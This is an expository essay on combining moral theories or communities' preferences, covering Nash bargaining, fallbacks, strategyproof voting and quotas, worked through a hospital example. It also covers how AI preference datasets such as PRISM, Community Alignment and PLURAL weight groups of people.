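B and C both want the prayer room and A doesn't mind it, so $z = 1$. With $y = 0$, the product depends on the chance of X as follows:

| Chance of X | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 5.72 |
| 0.32 | 1.60 | 2.36 | 1.72 | 6.49 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 6.16 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

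The product is largest when the chance of X is about 0.32. Giving the kitchen rule a chance as well would lower the product slightly, because each percentage point would raise B's gain by 1.69% but reduce C's by 1.73%. The solution is therefore a 32% chance of X, a guaranteed prayer room and no meat-free kitchen.

If A doubles all its figures, its gains and every product in the table double too, but the product that was 0.32 is still the largest. The same would happen if B or C changed its unit.

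Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that Nash proved only his solution satisfies:

- Rescaling a party's utilities does not change the outcome.
- No other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties with the same utilities and the same fallback get the same.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

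The first condition removes the need for a common scale, but it is an assumption. Someone who thinks that A really has more at stake than C will want the outcome to reflect that.

The solution nevertheless implies a scale. Near the maximum, a small change raises the product only if the communities' percentage gains outweigh their percentage losses. The board would reach the same verdict on small changes if it added up the figures after dividing each community's by its gain from the agreement, which is 1.58 for A, 2.37 for B and 1.73 for C. On those scales X scores

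$$\frac{5}{1.58} - \frac{2}{2.37} - \frac{4}{1.73} \approx 0$$

which is why the solution neither adopts X outright nor rejects it. A community that gains little from the agreement has a small scale, so each of its points counts for more. And because the gains start from the fallback, changing the fallback changes the scales.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's bargaining rule with two others. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives every party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. If that means the most a community could get without pushing another below its fallback, X has a 32% chance and the kitchen 15%. Like Nash's rule, this one doesn't require a common scale. The *egalitarian solution* does, because it maximizes the smallest gain. It gives X a 33% chance on the original figures but 21% if A doubles its figures.

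The same paper shows that Nash's rule disadvantages cautious parties. Two people divide a pie, and one values a share at its size while the other, who dislikes risk, values it at the square root of its size. Nash's rule gives the cautious person only a third of the pie, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 38%. Because she is cautious, a small share already gives her much of what she wants, so the other person gives up little to satisfy her. If the hospital derives its figures from choices between gambles, a community that dislikes risk will be at the same disadvantage.

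### Choosing the fallback

When the bargaining parties are moral theories, there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, therefore choose the fallback for the quality of its results. They suggest doing nothing, following a randomly chosen theory, or assigning every theory the worst available outcome by its own standards. The hospital could use any of these, or the majority vote its rules already prescribe.

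| If the talks fail | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board votes on each rule by majority | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The hospital adopts no rules | 0.32 | 0 | 1 |
| A randomly chosen community decides | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Each community counts as getting its worst package | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1 |

The chance that A's families can bury their dead on time ranges from 0% to 83% depending on the fallback, although the communities' figures are the same in every row.

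A party is in a strong position when it can accept the result of failing to agree. If that result is a majority vote, C gets its favourite package, the prayer room alone, and has no reason to agree to anything else. If the result is the worst package, C has more to fear than the others, since its worst package scores −7. It therefore makes large concessions and ends up 2.4 points worse off than if the hospital had changed nothing.

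The worst-package fallback is also flawed because adding an absurd option can lower it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding any option that another option beats by everyone's standards. For the hospital, this rules out packages without the prayer room, and the chances become 52% for X and 70% for Y.

Letting a random community decide also involves a hidden choice, though it looks more neutral. The table assumes that A, if chosen, would leave alone the rules it doesn't care about. If A would instead adopt them to please its neighbours, the fallback already gives the kitchen a two-in-three chance and makes the prayer room certain. No deal can then improve on the fallback for everybody, and A's chance of X falls from 44% to 33% because it no longer has those votes to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this fallback is undefined when a theory is indifferent between its top options,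 so a board that uses it needs a rule for such cases.

### Dividing the resources first

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose another fallback, in which each moral theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. The theory's representative may spend that share or make contracts with the others. Plant (2022) had already described such internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*. The idea suits donations best. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor torn between two theories that disagree only about charities. It considers a proposal that she give 60% of her donations to global health, matching her credence in the theory that favors it.

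Splitting the money between theories can waste it, as an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours paying for fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them and favours paying for contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money, the effects cancel out. In the example, spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 under total utilitarianism and −10 under anti-natalism, contraception is the reverse, and malaria nets are worth 3 under both. The split is worth 0 under each, so the product of the two theories' gains over the split is largest when all the money goes to nets.

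When a choice cannot be divided, the theories get lottery tickets instead of money. Suppose floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone can block either shaft completely, or leave both open, which saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

| Choice | All animals equal | Canaries count a quarter |
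|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

With equal credence in the theories, the coin toss is the fallback. Both representatives prefer to block neither shaft, so they agree on that.

The hospital's rules also cannot be divided, and a lottery with equal tickets would let a randomly chosen community decide. Of the fallbacks considered here, this comes closest to giving the communities equal say, because it depends on their weights and favourite packages rather than the hospital's current rules. If the board were dividing a chaplaincy budget, proportional shares would be simpler.

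But ownership is less obvious for a hospital than for a donor. Jane owns her money, so she can assign it to her theories as she likes. At the hospital, members of both A and C may say they are entitled to their relatives' bodies, regardless of their share of the patients. Choosing a fallback would then mean settling part of the dispute before the bargaining began.

### Objections to bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have several objections to Nash's rule, and they consider its dependence on the size of the agenda a serious one. Suppose the board negotiates about X alone, with each community's worst outcome as its fallback. A's gain is $5x$, B's is $2(1-x)$ and C's is $4(1-x)$, so the product is proportional to

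$$x\,(1-x)^2$$

The maximum is at one third, A's share of the communities. The stakes have no effect. When the board bargains over all three rules, the chance of X rises to 83%, because A can make concessions on rules it doesn't care about.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related result about splitting a single issue. Two people who bargain over a bundle each get half its value. If each cares about a different part of the bundle and they can bargain over the parts separately, both get everything they want. Larger agendas allow better deals, but nobody can negotiate everything at once. Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament. Separate sessions can produce cycles, or a series of decisions that is worse than another series according to every theory. A single session covering a whole life would avoid this but be impossible to work out.

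Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agenda should contain every plan the person can decide on now. That excludes plans for the rest of her life but includes any small set of choices she can consider together. This works well for the hospital, where the board can settle three rules at one meeting. It helps less with next year's votes, because a community that concedes today has no guarantee of getting anything in return.

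Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how Nash's rule treats chance. A donor choosing between a poverty charity and an animal welfare charity might be unsure which cause matters more. If each charity does the same amount of good with every pound, maximising a weighted sum means giving everything to one of them. Nash's rule, with the worst outcome as fallback, allows him to split the money in proportion to his credences, which many people would find more natural. But under the rule, tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner is just as good, and people who want to split their donations rarely see the two as equivalent.

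The hospital could implement a 32% chance of X in two ways. It could draw lots once and keep the result for years, or release bodies promptly on about one day in three. If utility is proportional to the share of days, the two are equivalent under the rule. The communities may still see them differently, because the first plan gives A about a two-in-three chance of getting nothing.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, who disagree about whether randomizing is acceptable, offer the option of skipping the final lottery and choosing whatever had the best chance of winning it. If the board did this for each rule, it would reject X under both the no-rules and random-community fallbacks, and A would get nothing for the 32% or 44% chance it had bargained for.

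Bargaining is less vulnerable to fanaticism, because A cannot win by inflating its one concern. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection is incomplete. A theory with 1% of the weight can prevail if a breakdown of the talks would hardly hurt it but would hurt the other theories far more than conceding would. This danger is familiar in communities, where a group that loses little by walking out has an advantage unrelated to how much it cares about the issue.

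In their working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. In the 2024 published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they softened this to "neither is it clearly inferior". For a board, the stronger case for bargaining is practical, since communities that negotiate a deal themselves have a reason to keep to it that a formula doesn't give them. But the board should settle the fallback and the agenda before the talks begin, because these determine much of the result.

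### Software that votes on behalf of theories

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman used simulations to compare two ways of letting moral theories share control of a software agent. The agent again must decide whether to divert a trolley, and in some versions it can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. They specified how bad each outcome is under utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and under deontology, which here counts only the harm the agent causes.

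In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes for the whole run. At each step, the programs cast votes for or against the possible actions, the system multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to spend its budget to best serve its theory. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It does not use the Nash bargaining solution, and the programs cannot make binding deals.

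*Variance voting* takes each theory's actual scores for the actions, normalizes their variance and adds them up in proportion to credence, with no strategy on the programs' part.

With a single trolley and two options, Nash voting always chose the option favored by the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track. Each theory's program used all its votes because there was no later decision to save them for. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and the programs had no information about how many people the second would threaten, they sometimes saved votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the decision. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the decision even with one trolley.

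A second experiment offered a compromise. Here $n$ is the number of people on the main track:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-n$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but when $n$ is large it is close to the best outcome under both. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise, because whichever theory had slightly more credence could secure its first choice. The compromise appeared occasionally when the programs were trained without information about which theory they were competing against. Variance voting chose it regularly when the credences were similar. However, the useless "doomsday" option that distorted variance voting had no effect on Nash voting.

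These results come from toy worlds with hand-written scores, so they cannot show how either method would handle real traditions. They do show that bargaining contributes the ability to make promises. The Nash voters had budgets and intensities but could not promise each other anything, so the stronger side had no reason to compromise.

Later proposals replace the small learning programs with language models. In an *automated parliament*, each delegate is a model instructed to represent one moral theory. The delegates draft answers to a question, revise each other's drafts and score the results, and the system chooses the answer with the highest weighted score. In an early prototype, the developers tested only how well language models scored answers by each theory's standards, not whether the delegates reached good compromises. The final step adds up the scores, which still assumes that a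 0.8 from one theory means the same as a 0.8 from another.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses argument instead of votes. The designer first ranks the moral theories, and higher-ranked theories take priority. Where theories share a rank, the system compares plans by looking back on how each might turn out and checking which arguments defeat others. Szabo and Modgil likewise suggest structured dialogue as an alternative to combining numbers. Arguments can expose a mistaken belief, such as the one C may hold about broth, but if two communities agree on the facts and still disagree about the dead, the decision requires another method.

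*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested how language models debate moral questions. It paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, with up to four rounds of debate each. The pairs agreed at once in 53% to 66% of cases and failed to agree by the end in 9% to 17%. The models differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. But none of them represented a tradition or had anything to trade, so a model could have changed its verdict because it was persuaded or just because it yields easily. In a real parliament, a tradition whose delegate yields easily would lose influence for reasons unrelated to how much it has at stake.

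Delegates trained on human negotiations may also copy the flaws in those negotiations. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that people often settle for deals that leave possible gains unused, and that models trained to imitate them reproduce both this waste and the inequalities of power in the records. If small communities have usually given in to large ones, a delegate for A could learn to give in too, even when A has votes to sell.

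## Limiting the gain from exaggerating

A delegate who gives in too easily loses influence for its own community, while one who misstates what the community wants can take influence from the others. Economists call such misstatement *strategic misreporting*. Normalization stops C from gaining by inflating all its figures, but C can still gain by changing the proportions between them.

### Understating a safe issue

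If the figures are honest and the board uses variance normalization, it rejects the faster release of the dead and adopts the kitchen rule and the prayer room. C gains 3 from the prayer room and loses 3 from the kitchen rule, so the package is worth 0 to C.

The prayer room would pass with B's support alone, so C's support isn't needed. Suppose C reports 0 for it. C's scale falls from 2.92 to 2.50, which raises its objection to the kitchen rule from 1.03 to 1.20, still too little to outweigh B's support of 1.49. But C's objection to rule X also rises, from 1.37 to 1.60, and only 1.26 is needed to defeat that rule. C can therefore move some of its strength from X to the kitchen rule by claiming that it would lose 4.7 from the kitchen rule instead of 3.

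| C's report for X, Y and Z | Score for X | Score for Y | Score for Z | Rules adopted | True value to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, +3 (honest) | −0.11 | +0.46 | +2.14 | Y and Z | 0 |
| −4, −3, 0 | −0.34 | +0.29 | +1.11 | Y and Z | 0 |
| −4, −4.7, 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.11 | Z | +3 |

C gets its favourite package by lying about two rules, one it supports and one it opposes. Range normalization is just as vulnerable. If C claims to care only about X, the rule fails at −0.22 instead of passing at +0.38, and C avoids a loss of 4.

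B can respond by cutting its own figure for the prayer room from 3 to 1, which brings back the meat-free kitchen at +0.22. But if B also writes 0, the prayer room gets no support, and the hospital loses a rule that two communities want and nobody opposes. Only A has nothing to gain from lying, because all its strength is already on burial.

The incentive depends on what a community knows. If it thinks that a little extra strength on vote $k$ would change the result with probability $p_k$, and its true stake is $g_k$, it does best under variance normalization to report figures proportional to

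$$p_k\,g_k$$

These are its honest figures only if every $p_k$ is the same, which is also when quadratic voting rewards honesty. C knows that the prayer room is safe, so its $p_k$ for that vote is zero.

### What an honest rule has to ignore

A method for combining preferences is *strategyproof* if no party can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. In a single yes-or-no vote, a community that supports a proposal will submit whatever report makes adoption most likely, whether it wants the proposal slightly or desperately. A strategyproof method must therefore give slight and desperate supporters the same influence.

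*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example with two people who each stand to gain or lose either 1 or 2 from a decision. If they disagree, maximising the sum of their utilities means siding with the person who has more at stake. But both would then claim a stake of 2, so the best rule that gives no one a reason to lie, and treats both people equally and both options equally, is a vote with a coin toss to break ties.

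With three or more possible outcomes, the limits are stricter. Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies when the parties may have any preferences and the method follows them whenever they all agree. The only strategyproof method is then *random dictatorship*, which draws one party by lot and does what it wants, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. More methods are strategyproof when the parties vote separately on each rule and their stakes add up, because their preferences over packages of rules can take fewer forms.

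Wojtowicz and colleagues also explain that every strategyproof method in effect gives each party its favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on the other parties' reports. Variance normalization breaks this condition because C's report about the prayer room changed what C could get on the kitchen, and C's honest report did not select the best result available.

### A quota of strong claims

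Linking many decisions can reveal how strongly people care, which a single decision can't. Jackson and Sonnenschein ask each person to report a stake for every decision, but fix how often each stake may appear. If stakes of −2, −1, +1 and +2 are equally common, a person facing 100 decisions must report each one 25 times. The method then treats the reports as true and selects the option with the higher total.

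Suppose someone has a stake of 2 in one decision and 1 in another. If she swaps the two figures in her report, she gains influence where she cares less and loses it where she cares more. She therefore does better by reporting honestly, provided she expects similar opposition in both. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of adding up honest figures. Groups that coordinate their reports gain almost nothing either.

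Some small lies are unavoidable, because a person's real concerns rarely fit the quota exactly. If all levels of stakes are equally common, she must misstate her stakes in about a third of decisions on average when there are four decisions, but in only about 7% when there are 100. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened the limit on such lies in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness and confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

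Three votes are too few for this to protect the hospital. Suppose each community may mark one rule as strong, which counts as 2, while its other preferences count as 1. If everyone is honest, X fails at −1 and the kitchen passes at +1. If C marks the kitchen instead of X, both rules tie. If a tie leaves things as they are, C again gets the prayer room alone. If the board tosses a coin for each tie, C no longer gains from lying, because it risks losing 4 on X and ends up half a point worse off on average.

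Jackson and Sonnenschein note that their method requires no comparison between people. It requires none because the comparison is already in the rule that the board asks it to carry out. If every community has to fill the same quota, each column contains the same figures, apart from order and sign, so all six normalization formulas would give every community the same scale. A common quota is therefore itself a normalization, and it treats a newcomer with one mild preference as having as many strong concerns as A. Different quotas would avoid this, but to set them the board would have to know in advance how often each community cares strongly, which is much of what it was trying to find out.

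### Saving votes in the laboratory

*Storable votes* achieve something similar without fixing how often a party may make a strong claim. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) gave each participant one ordinary vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals, to use whenever they liked. The 182 students in the main sessions voted in groups of two, three or six on series of two or three proposals. A computer randomly assigned each student a stake of up to 100 points for or against each proposal, and students earned their stake in money whenever a vote went their way.

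The researchers compared voting methods on a scale from 0, for settling every disagreement at random, to 100, for always following the side with more at stake. Storable votes scored 38 points higher than ordinary votes in groups of two, where any disagreement under ordinary voting ends in a tie. They scored 4 points higher in groups of six and 3 points lower in groups of three.

With two voters and two proposals, the students' best strategy was to spend all their bonus votes on the first proposal if their stake in it was above 50, and otherwise to save them all. Many instead cast one vote for low stakes, two for middling ones and three for high ones. Casting more votes for higher stakes was still enough to produce nearly all the predicted benefit.

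The result for groups of three is a warning for the hospital. An odd number of voters can't tie, so ordinary majority voting already does fairly well. And someone who has saved votes can dominate the last decision without caring much about it. The experiment also made honesty easier than it would be for the communities, because participants didn't know each other's stakes and had no reason to think any proposal was safe.

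In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, Engelmann and Grimm (2006) tested the quota itself. In a simple voting game with changing partners, participants overwhelmingly exaggerated their preferences, but the quota captured nearly all the achievable gains.

### Directions instead of intensities

The same problem arises when a developer trains one language model on many people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each possible answer by a list of features, such as its length or tone. Each person has a weight for every feature, and her utility from an answer is the weighted sum:

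$$u_n(y) = \phi(y)\cdot\theta_n$$

where $\phi(y)$ lists the features of answer $y$ and $\theta_n$ lists person $n$'s weights. Averaging the features of the answers a model chooses, relative to choosing at random, gives a single list of numbers $\psi$, which the researchers call the model's *impact*. Each person's benefit from the model is then $\theta_n\cdot\psi$, and the best model by the sum of utilities is the one whose impact maximizes

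$$\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi$$

This is the same weighted sum that a hospital board would use, so anyone who overstates $\theta_n$ pulls the model towards her own preferences.

To prevent this, Wojtowicz and colleagues record only which of two answers each person prefers on each question. Voting is then strategyproof under any rule where an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. People can't exaggerate because the method ignores how strong their preferences are, and they can't gain influence on one question by voting falsely on another. Narrow normalization of a single yes-or-no vote is safe from exaggeration for the same reason. Neither method prevents communities from trading votes.

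Random dictatorship belongs to this family too. A system can pick a person at random for each question and give the answer that person prefers. A single model that varies its answers can usually give everyone the same expected benefit as this lottery, so a developer doesn't have to run one.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual method of training on human preferences, comes close to this lottery by accident. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model on the pooled comparisons. Under the linear model, the result benefits each person as much as a system that copies a randomly chosen participant on every question. People can still exaggerate when their choices are inconsistent. Suppose a mild preference leads someone to choose one answer 73% of the time. If she acts as though her preference were twice as strong, she chooses it 88% of the time and has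 more influence on the model. Once everybody always chooses the answer they prefer, nobody can exaggerate any further.

### What honesty costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, which ignores intensity, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The worst case occurs when a small group with a very strong preference opposes a large majority with a weak one, which is how A would describe the dispute over burial.

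They then used real choices about four subjects to estimate the loss from random dictatorship. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question.

| Subject | Share of achievable benefit lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which charities should receive surplus food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
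| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The four samples ranged from 19 people connected with a food charity to 2,387 people who compared language models' answers. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on which features counted in favour of an option but disagreed about how much. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. None of the four datasets contained the extreme pattern behind the worst case.

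These losses come from both using a lottery and ignoring stakes. If 70% of people prefer one answer, 30% prefer the other and all care equally, a majority vote loses nothing, while random dictatorship loses 60% of the achievable benefit. The percentages also depend on how the researchers estimated stakes, because their method gives larger weights to people who choose more consistently, whether or not those people care more. The assumption that utility is linear in the chosen features seems less important. When the researchers added squared terms to people's utilities, the choices that were best under the linear model lost at most 4% of the achievable benefit.

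Random dictatorship and the sum of utilities each left some of the people who compared language models' answers worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore consider guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit, which works like giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This lowers the average benefit and gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are.

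Every protection against exaggeration discards some evidence about stakes. Normalization discards the overall size of a community's figures, a quota also discards the number of strong concerns the community has, and votes on direction keep only which side the community is on. How much evidence the board should give up depends on how easily the communities can manipulate that evidence.

### Texts, surveys and delegations

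If the board takes its figures from religious texts, the risk of exaggeration is small. Whoever wrote a burial law could not have known that a hospital would weigh it against a dietary rule. The scholar who turns the text into numbers knows about the comparison and could still exaggerate, so the board should choose someone with no stake in the result.

Past surveys are also fairly safe, because respondents answered before anyone planned to use their answers this way. The next survey loses that protection once the board announces that it will use those answers too. Even then, one member among 2,500 has little to gain from lying, unless the community's leaders tell everyone how to answer.

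Organized delegations are the hardest case because they know the agenda, often know one another's positions, and can work out which votes are safe. *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2012) mentions negotiations between political parties as a setting where people have reason to exaggerate. The board can reduce the incentive by collecting sealed figures on many subjects before anyone knows which will come to a vote. It can also compare a delegation's figures with its members' answers to earlier surveys, which would make C's sudden indifference to the prayer room stand out.

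If the board can do neither, it should rely on outside evidence of stakes, such as sacrifices people have already made, and use votes about direction only where that evidence is missing.

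## How preference datasets for language models set the stakes

Developers of language models usually pay individuals to judge answers rather than bargain with organized delegations. Typically someone writes or receives a prompt, reads several answers from language models, and either picks the best or rates each of them. The developer may then fit a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and use its scores to train the language model. Other methods train on the judgments directly. The designers of a dataset decide how many people to recruit in each country, what those people discuss and how they may answer. These choices affect how much influence groups such as Hindus or secular French people have on the model, even though nobody has to decide how much weight to give each group.

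Three public preference datasets come from research on *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to make AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one averaged person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with language models and rate the replies. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had people in five countries choose between answers during 2025. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built *PLURAL* from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, using language models to turn people's survey answers into *triplets*. Each triplet consists of a prompt, an answer the respondent would supposedly prefer and one she would supposedly reject.

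| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 20 |
| Records | 68,371 rated answers | 233,319 choices | about 500,000 triplets |
| Source of prompts | Participants | A language model and the annotators | Language models |
| Source of answers | 21 language models | One model, mostly told to vary the values | Three language models |
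| Form of a record | Slider score for each answer | One choice among four answers | A preferred and a rejected answer |

### Who supplies the records

If a developer pools all the records, a country's weight depends on how many it supplies. In PRISM, the United States and Britain account for more than 40% of participants. Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched the census, which their recruitment platform offered only for these two countries and only for 300 people or more. They acknowledge that this tilts the whole dataset towards two Western nations.

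Community Alignment has 1,192 annotators in India and 505 in France, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. India has about twenty times the population of France, so this ratio weights neither countries nor people equally. Zhang and colleagues also offer a subset that better matches each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, with 775 Indians and 225 French people, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. A developer who uses this subset to be fair within each country also increases India's influence relative to France.

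PLURAL includes 100 respondents per country, so Iceland counts as much as China. This matters only if a developer pools responses from different countries. Agarwal and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each country they tested.

The number of records per person matters as well. PRISM asked everyone for six conversations. In Community Alignment the median was 26 conversations and the maximum 249, so the busiest annotator had nearly ten times the influence of a typical one. An older dataset from the AI company Anthropic was even less balanced. Zhang and colleagues note that it had 115 annotators, but 28 of them supplied most of the judgments. Influence then depends partly on how much time people have for paid annotation, which says nothing about their stakes. PLURAL avoids this by giving every respondent five triplets for each of 41 groups of survey questions. (For 2,000 respondents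 that makes 410,000 triplets, somewhat fewer than the reported total.)

Recruitment can also miss its targets. Of the Indian annotators in Community Alignment, 69% were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and everyone needed some English to read the instructions. Zhang and colleagues report these problems and warn against treating even the balanced subset as fully representative.

### Which questions come up

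For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to choose topics for six conversations: two with no set subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. The topics also affected which models people favoured. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in those with no set subject, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

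For Community Alignment, a language model wrote 1,146 prompts about everyday matters such as writing, travel and careers, under instructions to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in the prompts they wrote themselves, but the prepared prompts are the ones Zhang and colleagues gave to many people to study disagreement. The dataset is therefore least informative about disagreement on some of the subjects where people have most at stake.

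PLURAL takes its subjects from the survey. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. Dropping these makes sense for a dataset meant to guide advice, but it removes some of the survey's few clues about what people give up for their beliefs. Because each group produces five triplets, a subject that the survey divides among three groups counts three times as much as a subject with one group.

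The mix of prompts can matter a lot. Suppose 100 prompts, some about work and the rest about marriage, ask for advice when someone's own wishes conflict with family tradition. Ten people from country M and ten from country N judge each prompt, so each country supplies 1,000 records. On work, nine in ten people from M side with the person's own wishes, while people from N are evenly split. On marriage, people from M are evenly split, while nine in ten people from N side with tradition.

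| Prompts | Records favouring own wishes | Records favouring tradition |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on work, 20 on marriage | 1,240 | 760 |
| 50 on work, 50 on marriage | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 on work, 80 on marriage | 760 | 1,240 |

In the first row, M is evenly divided on 20 prompts and N on 80. A country's records cancel out on the prompts where it is evenly divided, so M contributes a net 640 records for people's own wishes and N only 160 for tradition, although both countries supplied the same number of records. People in N may disagree bitterly about work, so an even split doesn't mean that they are indifferent to it.

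If the model learns to treat the two subjects separately, it could still serve both countries fairly well. But if it learns a general attitude to tradition, whoever chose the prompts has largely determined that attitude. We can't tell from the records whether the resulting attitude is right. If a question about marriage matters more than four times as much to people in N as a question about work does to people in M, the two countries' combined stakes favour tradition even with the first mix.

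If the developer averaged each country's answers to each prompt and then applied variance normalization, M's advantage over N would shrink from 4:1 to 2:1. Range normalization would remove it.

### Which answers people can choose from

Someone can express a preference only if the answers on offer differ in a way she cares about. Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers usually differ in such ways, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress personal autonomy.

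The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. In every country, people's choices were spread widely along both dimensions. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival one.

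Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and all four answers offer secular comfort. An annotator who would have wanted a prayer still has to choose one, and might pick the shortest. Her choice counts as much as anyone else's, even though it reflects her preference for short answers rather than her religion.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much this limits training. They had an automated judge compare answers to PRISM's prompts and pick the one that better expressed a given set of values, such as traditional ones. They kept the judge's preference fixed to see what difference the answers made. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on the judge's picks and had the same judge compare it with the original model. The judge found the trained model more traditional 53% of the time, barely above chance, when the picks came from PRISM's original answers, and 82% of the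 time when they came from sets of answers that a single model had written to represent diverse values. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, but it used the same standard for its picks and its final comparisons, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

Community Alignment uses sets of answers meant to reflect diverse values and adds one ordinary answer at the start of each conversation. Less common views are more likely to appear in these sets, but a language model's output still determines which values are included. For a question about funerals, the model might produce a religious answer and a secular one, neither of which mentions burial before sunset.

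The YouGov survey also suggests that countries are poor substitutes for belief systems. On these everyday prompts, people within each country differed greatly on both dimensions, while the countries differed little from one another. Giving every country equal weight may therefore do little to balance the traditions within them.

### Strength and indifference

PRISM is the only one of the three datasets that records strength as a number. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly because it captures how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. They concede that it adds noise and that its scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. A participant who tends to use the ends of the scale might score two answers 80 points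 apart where another would score them 30 apart.

The slider also measures only how good an answer is, not how much the question matters. A participant might give 90 both to a good reply about abortion and to a good reply about a recipe. PRISM includes importance ratings, but only for qualities of language models in general. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, and the importance of a model's alignment with their values at 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings show that people disagree about whether a model should reflect their values at all, but they don't show which decisions have the highest stakes for them.

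In Community Alignment, an annotator's choice shows which of the four answers she prefers, but not how strongly. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons. Some of these explanations may reveal how strongly they felt, but a developer would have to find a fair way to turn them into numbers.

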